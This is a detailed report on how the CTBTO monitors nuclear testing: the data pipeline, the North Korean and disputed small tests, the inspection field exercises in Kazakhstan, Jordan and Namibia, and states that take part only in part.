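Suppose the ground shakes somewhere in Central Asia. The waves reach the nearest seismic stations within a minute or two and more distant ones several minutes later. Within minutes of receiving the data, IDC computers search each station's recording for signals that stand out from the background noise. They record each signal's arrival time, strength, frequency and the direction it seems to have come from.

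A signal from a single station rarely shows exactly where an event took place, so software compares the lists of signals from all the stations and works out which ones probably have the same origin. It does this three times as more data arrive, producing a Standard Event List each time. Analysts then go through the third list, removing false events and correcting times and locations, to create the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

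CTBTO has published two different timetables for these products. A CTBTO account of data processing gives the longer delays in the table and describes the time for the analysts' review as current. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* gives the shorter delays, and CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* also gives them for the first two lists.

| Product | What it adds | Longer timetable | Shorter timetable |
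|---|---|---|---|
| First event list | Primary seismic and hydroacoustic data | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Second event list | Auxiliary seismic and infrasound data | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Third event list | Data that arrived late | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Reviewed bulletin | Corrections by analysts | 4 to 6 days | 2 days |

The shorter timetable is most likely the target for after the treaty enters into force. The commission is drafting an operational manual of the data centre's procedures, which the first Conference of the States Parties will have to adopt. Analysts are already faster than in 2005, when they worked only during business hours and normally finished the bulletin within ten days, with far fewer stations to review. Governments can get the raw data within minutes and have their own experts examine them without waiting for the bulletin.

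States also have a say in how the software works. The IDC has developed NET-VISA, a program that uses statistics to find the set of events that best explains the signals from the whole network. It takes into account prior information, such as how often events occur in a region. In 2025 an expert group of the member states reviewed six presentations about the program. Working Group B, the commission's verification committee, then agreed that analysts could start from the program's event list, which they still review.

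After the review, software removes events that were clearly caused by nature or by human activities other than nuclear explosions. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, expected 65 to 70 percent of the events in the reviewed bulletin to remain after this screening. An event remains on the list because the standard criteria could not exclude it, which does not make it a suspected nuclear test.

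Evidence from radionuclide stations takes longer, because the wind must first carry particles or gases to a detector. Certain combinations of radioactive substances can prove that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves cannot do. Analysts use weather data to model the path of the air and find out where the material came from. But reactors and medical isotope factories also release xenon, and the background level varies considerably. The commission has been studying this background since 2008 with European Union funding, and in 2025 it had three mobile detectors in Japan. It also runs regular proficiency tests for its laboratories, as the chemical weapons commission did for those it planned to use.

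### Why states judge the data

The IDC provides data and bulletins to the signatory states "for their assessment", as CTBTO puts it. The secretariat can say whether an event's signals resemble those of an explosion, but governments judge what the event was, and will still do so after the treaty enters into force.

This division of labour also has practical reasons. Governments can combine the network's data with satellite images and secret intelligence, which the secretariat does not have. The secretariat depends on money and stations from the states that accuse each other. If it found one of them guilty without a treaty in force, that state could stop sending data, and the network would lose coverage where coverage is most needed.

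The arrangement works only if states can analyse the data they receive. In 2005 the commission had 175 members, but only 88 had nominated anyone to use the data. Many governments have no seismologists to spare. The secretariat therefore offers training and free software for national data centres, which receive and study the data in each country. Since a special programme began in 2022, 17 states have set up such a centre or revived an old one, and 19 have received equipment. Without this help, most members would have to rely on the judgement of a few technically advanced countries.

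### The North Korean tests

North Korea carried out nuclear tests in October 2006, May 2009, February 2013, January and September 2016, and September 2017. The network detected all six, according to a 6 February statement by CTBTO (2026).

North Korea's 2006 test was its hardest to detect. The US government estimated the yield at less than a kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT), and the network was still far from complete. Even so, about twenty of the network's seismic stations recorded the explosion, which had a magnitude of roughly 4.1. About two weeks later, a station in Yellowknife, in northern Canada, detected xenon consistent with a release from North Korea.

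North Korea's nuclear explosions grew larger as the monitoring network expanded. More than ninety stations recorded the 2013 test, which had a magnitude of about 4.9, and a station in Japan detected xenon nearly two months later. The 2017 test reached a magnitude of about 6.1. But a larger explosion does not necessarily release more gas. The stations detected no xenon after the 2009 test, although it was stronger than the 2006 test.

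North Korea's nuclear tests showed that the unfinished network could detect and locate underground explosions of about a kiloton or more. The tests were easy cases in one respect, because North Korea announced each one and no government had to persuade others that the explosion was nuclear.

### Accusations of very small tests

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but no monitoring network can detect them all. The IMS was meant to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes or more anywhere in the world. Floyd told Chernenko that the limit is now 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. He expects further improvement and said artificial intelligence already helps analysts find weak signals. However, he said the network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero.

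This gap has led to disputes that the secretariat cannot settle. In 2019 the United States accused Russia of resuming nuclear tests, which Russia denied. The Russian state news agency TASS claimed in *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests* that Washington had given no proof and that the commission had confirmed Russia's compliance. But the network could not have confirmed compliance, since a lack of signal does not rule out an explosion below the network's detection limit.

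On 6 February 2026 the US undersecretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that China denied it. China's last official test was in 1996. On the day of the accusation, CTBTO stated that the network had detected no event at the time of the alleged test "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this.

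Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave further details at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, he put the time at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude at about 2.75. The signal was recorded at PS23, an IMS seismic station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

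Floyd responded the same day, confirming that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the level of a 500-tonne explosion, and these data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence. The published coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, although locations for such weak events can be very inaccurate. This statement does not contradict the earlier one, but readers of the first might well have concluded that the network had recorded nothing.

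The data supported the American claim that something had happened at 9:18, but not that it was a nuclear explosion. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, considered three possibilities: a test too weak for the network, a test the data centre had missed, and no test at all. Kitov re-examined the day using cross-correlation, which searches for weak signals by comparing recordings with those of known earlier events.

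Yeaw also said that China used decoupling to hide its tests. Decoupling means exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock and the tremor is smaller than the yield would suggest. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect*, 2026). The blast, in a tunnel, was meant to imitate a decoupled nuclear explosion (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). Such experiments may help to distinguish the signals, but they cannot show what happened in China in 2020.

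Yeaw concluded that undetectable tests make the treaty a "fig leaf". Floyd concluded the opposite, arguing that the treaty has other ways to address small explosions, including consultations between states and on-site inspections, but that they become available only once it is in force. His argument is stronger for future suspected tests than for this one, because the United States made its accusation public more than five years after the event. By then, the short-lived radioactive gases that inspectors look for would have decayed.

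In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the head of a private organization that supports the test ban, called on the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their former test sites to reduce suspicion before the treaty enters into force. He cited a 2023 proposal by Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, for the United States, Russia and China to let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. Nuclear material in these experiments does not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the detectors could show whether an experiment had stayed within that limit. Distant seismometers cannot provide this evidence, but states would have to admit rivals to some of their most secret facilities to collect it.

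### Tsunami warnings and other civil uses

Governments can also use the network's data for purposes other than detecting nuclear tests. In March 2005, about ten weeks after the Indian Ocean tsunami, the commission asked the secretariat at a special session to explore whether the data could help with tsunami warnings. The secretariat began sending data from selected seismic and hydroacoustic stations to warning organizations on a trial basis.

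The trial became a regular service. Warning centres receive the data almost in real time and can use them to estimate whether an undersea earthquake might cause a tsunami. Because they need speed above all, they don't wait the days that analysts take to complete a bulletin. In 2025 Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd states to sign a tsunami warning agreement with the commission.

After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear power plant in Japan in March 2011, the radionuclide stations tracked the radioactive material as it spread across the northern hemisphere within about two weeks. Their measurements helped governments see where the material had gone and that concentrations far from Japan were tiny. The commission has since joined an international plan for responding to nuclear and radiological emergencies.

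Scientists use the network's recordings to study whale migration, climate change and the monsoon. At the end of 2025, 60 researchers in 13 countries had free access to selected data under 28 contracts with the commission. These uses give states far from any test site a reason to support the network, and some states pay more than their assessed share. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan, for example, help to maintain auxiliary seismic stations in developing countries, where host states are supposed to cover the running costs but often cannot afford them.

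## Practice inspections for the test ban treaty

Nobody can carry out an on-site inspection under the CTBT until the treaty has States Parties to request one and an Executive Council to approve it. The commission has been preparing for inspections since 1997 and tests its preparations in exercises. In the largest, the integrated field exercises, inspectors spend weeks searching an area for signs of a fictional nuclear test while other experts play the suspected government. The commission held one in Kazakhstan in 2008 and one in Jordan in 2014, and a third began in Namibia in October 2026.

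### The rules that an exercise imitates

A State Party that suspects a nuclear explosion can support its request for an on-site inspection with data from the monitoring network and its own evidence. According to Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*, the council then has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. Inspectors have six days to reach the country and must start work within 72 hours of arriving.

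The deadlines are short because the evidence disappears. An underground explosion leaves a cavity, whose collapse causes small aftershocks that soon die away. Radioactive gases also decay. According to *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015), xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.24 days, so less than 4 percent of it remains after 25 days. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, so about 60 percent of it remains after the same period.

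CTBTO's *On-site inspections*, a 2009 brochure, gives the treaty's other limits. The inspection area may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Berlin, and the team may have at most 40 members at any time. The first phase lasts up to 25 days. Inspectors look for anything unusual from the air and on the ground, measure radiation, take samples and set up seismometers to record aftershocks. They then report to the council, which can vote to end the inspection. If it does not, the team can use slower and more intrusive methods, such as ground-penetrating radar and magnetic field mapping. An inspection can last 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension.

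The inspected state keeps some control through managed access, a continuing negotiation over where inspectors may go and what they may do there. It can close off a site of up to four square kilometres to protect secrets unrelated to nuclear testing. The team's report at the end of the inspection contains only facts.

Because inspections would be rare, the treaty does not provide for a permanent inspectorate like the one the OPCW trained in 1997. The Director-General would pick a team from a pool of trained experts, so the exercises also train people for this pool. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the first Conference of the States Parties is to approve the list of inspection equipment. Until then, the commission can buy and test instruments but cannot be sure that inspectors will be allowed to use them.

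### Kazakhstan, 2008

From 1999 to 2007 the commission practised parts of an inspection in seven smaller exercises. In Austria in 2000, for example, experts recorded the aftershocks of a real earthquake south of Vienna, and in Croatia in 2006 they practised setting up a base. In September 2008 the commission simulated a whole inspection for the first time, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out 456 nuclear tests.

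In the scenario, the monitoring network recorded an event of magnitude 4.05 on 22 August at an old test site in the invented state of Arcania. Arcania said it was an earthquake, but its rival Fiducia requested an inspection. The inspectors had to search an area of steppe measuring 25 by 40 kilometres, with almost no roads. CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)* puts the team at 49 people, with no more than 40 in the field at once. The simulated inspection lasted 23 days, including 17 days of field work. The secretariat spent about $6 million and shipped 50 tonnes of equipment. About 200 people took part or observed.

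The designers had placed about a dozen clues in the area. By 12 September the inspectors had spotted several, including trucks near a borehole with no construction under way, a new concrete platform over another borehole, and an orange trailer with a tent. They could not tell whether these were related, and their seismic survey had not located the original event, so they asked for more time, which frustrated the Arcanian side.

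The most heated dispute concerned an area that Arcania had kept closed because of unexploded ammunition. Arcania opened the area on 15 September but declared a restricted site of two by two kilometres inside it and limited where inspectors could go outside that site. Wang Jun, the head of the inspection team, accepted the restricted site but argued that the treaty did not permit the other limits. John Walker, a British disarmament expert who led the Arcanian side, refused to lift them, and Wang announced that his team would pack up the next day. That evening Wang proposed a flight over the site with radiation detectors instead, and Walker agreed.

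The inspectors found no evidence of a nuclear explosion, and the scenario did not include one. Arcania had been preparing a test when a natural earthquake struck. The tent covered the borehole for the bomb, and the trailer was meant for the instruments. Wang called this scenario "very dubious", because the treaty does not ban preparations for a test and its verification system is not designed to find them. Walker replied that a real team might also find nothing relevant and would still have to examine every suspicious feature.

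Most of the instruments worked well. The seismometers detected small blasts, equivalent to kilograms of dynamite, that local people had apparently set off at the edge of the area. Geophysicists could also see changes in the ground left by Soviet explosions decades earlier. The camp had more problems. Bad weather delayed setting up the base and the first flight, and modern generators repeatedly failed because of impurities in the local diesel. Inspectors also had to use some instruments they did not know, because states had donated them just before the exercise.

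### Jordan, 2014

The second exercise ran from 3 November to 9 December 2014, according to CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14)*. Mackby, who had been secretary of the treaty negotiations, attended as a technical observer. She reported 200 experts from 44 countries, while Labak, Chiappini and colleagues (2016) reported more than 250 from about 50. The experts brought 150 tonnes of equipment to an area of 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea. The inspection period was 30 days, and the organizers cut the first phase from 25 days to ten.

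This time the accused state was an invented one called Maridia. The network had recorded an event of magnitude 4 early on 28 October and then detected xenon-133, and Maridia's neighbour Alluvia had requested an inspection. Maridia said that an earthquake had caused the tremor and that the xenon came from a factory that made medical isotopes. Experts from seven countries, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, had written the scenario. To create evidence, they set off three chemical explosions and added radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analysed them.

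The inspectors marked 29 places of interest on their maps and soon concentrated on two. At one, a dirt road ended at a locked gate in a hillside. The inspectors suspected a tunnel and drew air from behind the gate through a tube. When one of them wiped a nearby pipe to collect traces, its cap came off in his hand, and Maridia's representative threatened to bar the team from the site because nobody had asked permission.

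The other place was an old quarry with cracked buildings, freshly ploughed ground and a pipe with wires coming out of it. Maridia declared it a restricted site and delayed the machines for sampling soil gas by a few days. The inspectors then found two forms of xenon as well as argon-37. Maridia insisted to the end that no test had taken place, but it had no convincing explanation for the xenon. The argon was not conclusive, since it forms when neutrons hit calcium and the quarry was limestone. Experts regarded the gases as strong evidence of an explosion, although the team made no such judgement in its report.

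Experts told Mackby that some inspectors had overlooked obvious clues, underestimated travel times and taken too few samples. A camera failed on the first flight, as did some radiation detectors, probably because the secretariat had not tested the equipment often enough while it was in storage. Rodents gnawed through cables almost every day, so the team lost some of its data.

Still, the commission had made considerable progress since 2008. It had run three build-up exercises in the two preceding years, and its inspectors used 15 of the treaty's 17 techniques, compared with ten in Kazakhstan. They did not use drilling or resonance seismometry, a method of searching for underground cavities. American experts, who were absent from the official teams in 2008, contributed long experience of nuclear testing. In CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, Walker,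 by then head of the evaluation team, called the exercise successful "on its own terms" and an improvement on 2008.

Summers and Bramnik note in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)* that the commission relied on support from signatory states to measure xenon and argon in 2014. By the time they described the plans for Namibia, the commission had everything it needed to measure xenon. It could send argon samples to an outside laboratory for analysis, but was still developing equipment to analyse them in the field.

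### Namibia, 2026

In 2008 Walker expected another major exercise in about four years, but it came six years later, and the next one followed twelve years after that. The commission first chose Sri Lanka to host the latter exercise in 2025, according to CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*, but the exercise moved to Namibia and started a year later than planned. To prepare, the commission took nearly 100 tonnes of equipment and more than 130 people to a build-up exercise in Hungary in 2024, as Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reported.

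The exercise in Namibia began on 10 October 2026, with a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Robert Floyd told Chernenko that the participants came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. One group plays the inspectors, while others play the inspected state or the states that requested the inspection. The designers placed physical evidence in the area but used no nuclear material.

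The exercise was still under way when Africanews published *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) on 5 November. It was due to end on 20 November, and its results are not yet known. One aim is to find out whether the commission has kept its skills after such a long gap.

| | Kazakhstan 2008 | Jordan 2014 | Namibia 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection area | 1,000 km² | 1,000 km² | About 900 km² |
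| People | About 200 | 200 to 250 | About 250 |
| Equipment | 50 tonnes | 150 tonnes | About 150 tonnes |
| Techniques, out of 17 | 10 used | 15 used | 14 fully available, 3 in part |
| Reported cost | $6 million, plus contributions | $10.3 million to $20 million | N$150 million |

Cost estimates for the Jordan exercise differ widely. Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* expected a total of $10.3 million, including donated equipment and services. Mackby later reported $10 million from the secretariat and another $10 million from the European Union and ten countries. The area and cost for Namibia come from Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026).

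### What a willing host cannot test

The exercises are good tests of what the commission controls, such as whether equipment arrives on time and works in bad weather, whether specialists use one another's findings, and whether people can follow the draft procedures. They are much weaker tests of how a government would behave if it had something to lose.

De Silva and Wicramasinghe (2025) point out in *The gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* that an exercise's organizers can choose the location and make arrangements well in advance, whereas a real inspection team would have only days. In Namibia, the secretariat could negotiate contracts for hotels and aircraft, test its radio links and train local experts before the exercise began. Kazakhstan provided a helicopter and pilots in 2008, according to the CTBTO's *Integrated on-site inspection*, but a state under suspicion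 might offer none of these advantages.

A host country can also set conditions, because the commission is its guest. For safety reasons, Kazakhstan let inspectors spend only six hours a day in the field. It also banned soil sampling and let the team collect air samples but not analyse them, so the controllers had to invent laboratory results. Wang could accuse Arcania of breaking the treaty, but he could not make that accusation against Kazakhstan over its conditions.

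Refusal and delay are also hard to simulate. If Arcania had turned the inspectors away at the border, 200 people would have had nothing to do, and the organizers have to finish by a fixed date. They use "injects", prepared interventions that speed up, disrupt or redirect the inspectors' work, to ensure that the team gets to try its techniques. De Silva and Wicramasinghe consider injects necessary but warn that they partly change the team's focus. In a real inspection, no control team would keep a government to a timetable if it wanted to wait for the xenon to decay.

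An exercise also cannot show how often inspectors would catch a state that hides its evidence well, because the designers want the team to have something to find. In Jordan they added the gases to samples. This tested the laboratory, but not whether gas from a real explosion would have seeped through the rock to where inspectors took the sample. Malcolm Coxhead, who led the drafting of the inspection manual, said in 2008 that a nuclear explosion is not easy to simulate and that a real one could not be set off.

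The simulations also stop before the politically hardest part. In both exercises, the vote to approve the inspection was part of the scenario, and the exercise ended once the two sides had signed the report. The exercises therefore didn't test how a council would decide whether Maridia was guilty, or how governments would respond if the evidence went against an ally.

The organizers reply that role-play covers at least some of this. Walker said his team deliberately made the inspectors' task difficult to improve the procedures, and the dispute over the restricted site nearly ended the inspection. In Jordan, one of the leading Maridians, Charles Carrigan, knew how the inspectors' soil-gas sampling equipment worked because he was a physicist from the American laboratory that had developed it. Floyd told Chernenko that such realism is very useful because nobody can foresee everything on paper.

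They also point to the evaluators, who watch the work in the field and at the base, and interview and survey the participants. The 2008 team included ten outside experts and expected to write several hundred pages. Such evaluation is a serious check on technical performance, although the evaluators were not entirely detached. Some belonged to the secretariat, and Walker had played the head of the inspected state before he led the evaluation in Jordan. Skilled actors and careful evaluators also cannot reproduce the pressure on a government that faces sanctions if inspectors find what it is hiding.

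### The unfinished manual

The treaty gives only basic rules for an inspection, and an operational manual is supposed to supply the details. The commission's Working Group B has never completed the manual. By 2005 the draft had grown to 766 pages and contained many unresolved issues. Coxhead proposed model texts to speed up the talks, but the members still had to agree on them.

For the exercise in Kazakhstan, the working group agreed on a 174-page test manual. It contained only a few brackets, which diplomats put around disputed wording. But several states made clear that they had accepted this text only for the exercise and kept their objections to the actual manual.

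Using the test manual revealed questions that the negotiators had not settled. Participants argued over whether the inspected state may comment on the team's progress report before it goes to Vienna. They also disagreed about whether inspectors who accidentally collect more information than their mandate allows must delete all the data from that trip or only the excess. A government could use such a question as a pretext for ending a real inspection.

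Some disputes reflect fears about military and commercial secrets. Certain states did not want inspectors to use satellite navigation because it would let them record the exact position of sensitive sites. Inspectors in the Kazakhstan exercise used it throughout without any problem, and Arms Control Today considered the restriction outdated because mobile phones already had the same function. The exercise could show that the devices were useful, but governments still had to decide whether to trust foreign inspectors with the coordinates of their own bases.

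The talks had paused for the exercise and resumed in 2009. An American diplomatic cable from that August, reproduced in Scoop's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, covers a single meeting and devotes paragraphs 8 to 90 to the manual. The commission's bodies all aim for consensus, according to VCDNP's *Governing the Atom* (2024), so a few governments can keep a clause open for a long time. The United States had also stayed away from the discussions on inspections after 2001, although its experts knew more about nuclear testing than those of almost any other country.

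The members have little reason to compromise while no inspection depends on what they decide, as in the chemical weapons commission. They have had no real inspections to learn from, only three large exercises in thirty years. Coxhead hoped the first exercise would help the negotiators move beyond what he called a "very theoretical way of thinking".

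## States that take part in test monitoring only in part

The United States stayed away from the talks on inspections after 2001, but it kept its seat on the test ban commission in Vienna and continued to contribute to the monitoring network. No commission rule prevents such partial participation. Several large states have paid late, held back data or left parts of the work to others, and all have remained members.

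### What a signature gives and requires

The Arms Control Association noted that 188 states had signed the CTBT by September 2026. Each has a seat and a vote on the commission, access to all the data and bulletins, and an annual bill based on the United Nations scale. Under the treaty text, reprinted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the permanent organization, once it exists, will deduct these payments from what its members owe.

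A signatory state does not have to ratify the treaty, host a station or send data. The treaty lists where stations should stand, but the duty to run them begins only when the treaty enters into force. Until then, the commission depends on its agreements and contracts with the host states.

A signatory must refrain from nuclear testing. In September 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council declared that a nuclear test would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). Eight days later the council recognised this statement in Resolution 2310, with 14 votes in favour and Egypt abstaining.

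| State | Signed | Ratified | Main gaps in participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1996 | No | No inspection work from 2001 to 2009, repeated arrears |
| China | 1996 | No | No regular data until 2014, interruption in 2018 and 2019 |
| Iran | 1996 | No | Data stopped in about 2007 |
| Russia | 1996 | 2000, withdrawn in 2023 | Several stations silent in August 2019 |
| India | No | No | No stations, no seat |
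| Pakistan | No | No | Observer only |
| North Korea | No | No | No part in the commission |

### American money, with and without inspections

The George W. Bush administration opposed the treaty as a whole and boycotted the inspection talks. According to The Washington Times (2007), it decided in 2002 to withhold the part of its annual dues meant for on-site inspections because it doubted the inspections would be effective. This part was about $800,000, less than 4 percent of annual dues of about $23 million.

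By May 2007 the United States' debt had grown to $38 million, mostly because it had also underpaid for the work it supported. In 2006 the State Department asked Congress for only $14 million, citing general budget cuts. It meant to ask for more the following year but missed an internal deadline. The commission warned that it could not finish the network without the American money, and its officials feared that other countries would also stop paying.

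The United States also lost its vote because of the arrears. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by the research arm of the US Congress, dates the suspension to 1 January 2007, although The Washington Times placed it in May. The United States paid another $3.5 million around the beginning of October and regained its vote, according to a later update by the Congressional Research Service.

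It lost the vote again on 1 January 2008 and recovered it by paying $23.8 million on 25 February, but the commission suspended it for the third time in three years on 1 January 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The United States still had access to the data after losing its vote. The Washington Times reported that most of the political appointees who dealt with the treaty therefore seemed unconcerned. Intelligence officials and some civil servants were concerned, because the commission could put instruments in countries such as China and Iran, where the United States had no access. The newspaper also reported that Americans could not work for the organization until Washington had paid its arrears. One official said this meant losing American "eyes and ears" in Vienna.

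Under Barack Obama, American experts returned to the inspection work in 2009 and the United States became a generous donor. The administration requested $33.0 million for the 2013 budget year, plus a special contribution of $3.5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States also pledged up to $25.5 million to rebuild a hydroacoustic station in the French Southern Territories, according to CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States*. This was the largest gift of its kind at the time and came weeks after a US pledge of equipment and services worth $8.9 million. The station completed the hydroacoustic network in 2017.

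In May 2016 the United States let the commission hold a familiarization activity for on-site inspections at the former test site in Nevada, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO)* (2018). The administration supported this inspection work, which its predecessor had boycotted, even though it expected no vote on ratification.

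Donald Trump's first administration requested $31.0 million for 2018, enough to pay the American share in full, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Funding Included in State FY 2018 Budget Request*. In his second term, the American position became less clear. In autumn 2025, Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing. In November, 168 states supported a UN draft resolution calling for the treaty's entry into force, and the United States cast the only vote against it, according to IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025). But the CTBTO lists the United States among the governments that made voluntary contributions in 2025, in money or in kind.

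By the end of 2025, the commission had collected about 84 percent of its dues for that year, compared with about 95 percent a year earlier. Roughly $22 million was unpaid, at the commission's own exchange rate, and only 104 states had paid in full. These totals do not show which states were late, but the United States must have paid at least part of its bill, because its share is more than a fifth of the budget and only about 16 percent was unpaid.

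### The long wait for Chinese data

China signed the treaty in 1996 and agreed to host eleven stations and a laboratory. Its stations did not begin sending data to Vienna until 1 January 2014, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Lassina Zerbo, then the commission's Executive Secretary, had negotiated with the Chinese government, and the Arms Control Association's readers voted him their person of the year for 2013, partly for his efforts. The commission certified the first five Chinese stations in 2017.

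Despite the delay, the commission detected North Korea's first three nuclear tests. Sensitive stations in South Korea, Japan and the Russian Far East were close enough to record seismic waves from tests of that size clearly.

Chinese stations matter more for detecting very small explosions and radioactive gases. A weak tremor may fade into background noise before it reaches a foreign station, and wind may carry gas over China for days, diluting it, before it reaches a detector abroad. The alleged test at Lop Nur in 2020 is an example of the seismic problem, since the American case relied on a weak signal at a station in Kazakhstan.

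China has also been accused of cutting off data after certification. An article from the Hudson Institute, the think tank where Yeaw later presented the American evidence on Lop Nur, cites a 2020 report in which the State Department said China frequently blocked the flow of data from its stations. The commission's spokesperson, however, said the five certified stations stopped transmitting in 2018, after their testing and certification had ended, and resumed in August 2019, when their operators signed contracts for the next phase. The spokesperson said the stations had sent data without interruption since then.

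These accounts are compatible if "frequently" refers to the earlier years, but they suggest different motives. A gap between contracts could be an ordinary administrative problem, but it could also be an excuse, because China could have kept the stations transmitting while the parties settled the terms. Either way, the commission lost data from all five stations for about a year and could do little except negotiate.

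### Iran's silent station

Iran has signed the treaty and is supposed to host five stations, including a primary seismic station near Tehran. That station sent data to Vienna for a few years but stopped around the beginning of 2007, shortly after the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme. Many observers saw the halt as retaliation, which would make it a rare case of a government using its station as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

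The commission can compensate for much of this loss because it has seismic stations in several countries around Iran, including Turkmenistan, Turkey and Oman. The Turkmenistan station was still unbuilt in 2007, when The Washington Times reported on the American arrears and Daryl Kimball called the country a "remote and strategic" area for the network. The station has since been completed. A radionuclide station in Kuwait covers some of the air that leaves Iran to the west and south, but only when the wind blows toward the station.

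These outside recordings were useful after an earthquake of about magnitude 4.5 in the Iranian province of Semnan on 5 October 2024, when rumours spread online that Iran had tested a nuclear bomb. Seismologists used openly available recordings to show that the tremor came from ordinary movement along a fault. Data from a nearby station would be most valuable for a weaker event, when only a few stations have a usable signal and analysts cannot easily tell an explosion from a small earthquake.

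### Russian stations after the Nyonoksa explosion

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. Three seismic stations and one infrasound station in the monitoring network recorded it. Two days later, the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to Vienna. The stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. The operators blamed communication and network problems.

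Technical faults are unlikely to have independently stopped several stations thousands of kilometres apart within days of a radioactive accident. The Hudson Institute article mentions only one station and says Russia may have shut it down to hide information about fallout. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said the accident was outside the commission's mandate and that sending data from the stations was voluntary. Around 20 August, Zerbo announced that two stations in eastern Russia were transmitting again and sending the data they had stored.

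Other countries could tell without the missing stations that something had happened. The waves had already reached four stations, and Norway's radiation authority detected a tiny amount of radioactive iodine near the Russian border but could not establish its source. The most useful evidence came from Russia's own weather service, which on 26 August published a list of short-lived radioactive substances found in nearby Severodvinsk. Outside experts concluded that a reactor had probably been involved. In October the United States said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea.

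The accident was not a nuclear test, so the missing data did not cause the commission to miss a violation. But the stations that stopped sending data were of the type that could prove a suspicious explosion was nuclear. If Russia switched off its detectors after a small underground test, proof would depend on enough gas reaching a foreign station, or on a government having its own aircraft or sensors in the right place.

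### Russia without its ratification

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, when Vladimir Putin signed a law that parliament had passed almost without debate. He wanted Russia to have the same status as the United States, which had signed but never ratified. The withdrawal changed little at the Preparatory Commission in Vienna. Russia kept its membership, which depends on having signed the treaty, and its right to vote, which depends on paying its contributions.

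Russia's stations kept operating after it withdrew its ratification, so the commission lost no data. Russia's duty not to test now rests on its signature, and would end if it made clear that it did not intend to become a party, which it has not done. After Trump accused Russia and China in 2025 of secret tests, Ryabkov said that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first, AP reported. In early 2026 Robert Floyd travelled to Moscow to argue against testing in a meeting with the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov.

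### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India was supposed to take part in the monitoring system until the last months of the negotiations. An early draft would have made entry into force depend on the states that hosted stations. India objected to any formula that put pressure on it to join, and withdrew its stations from the plan. The negotiators then tied entry into force to a list of states with reactors, which still includes India. They left the locations of one primary seismic, one infrasound and one radionuclide station "to be determined" at India's alphabetical place in the list of stations. India was one of three countries that voted against the treaty at the UN General Assembly in September 1996, while 158 voted for it.

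Stations outside India detected only some of the nuclear tests it announced in May 1998. Stations around the world recorded the explosions of 11 May, which together had a magnitude of about 5. India announced two more explosions on 13 May, with a combined yield of about 800 tonnes, but no known station detected them, not even the one at Nilore in Pakistan, about 740 kilometres away. The yields may have been much smaller than India claimed, or loose sand at the site may have absorbed part of the energy. The monitoring network now has stations in Nepal, Sri Lanka, Thailand and Kazakhstan, so it is very unlikely to miss a test of a kiloton or more in India. A station inside the country would help considerably in detecting much smaller tests.

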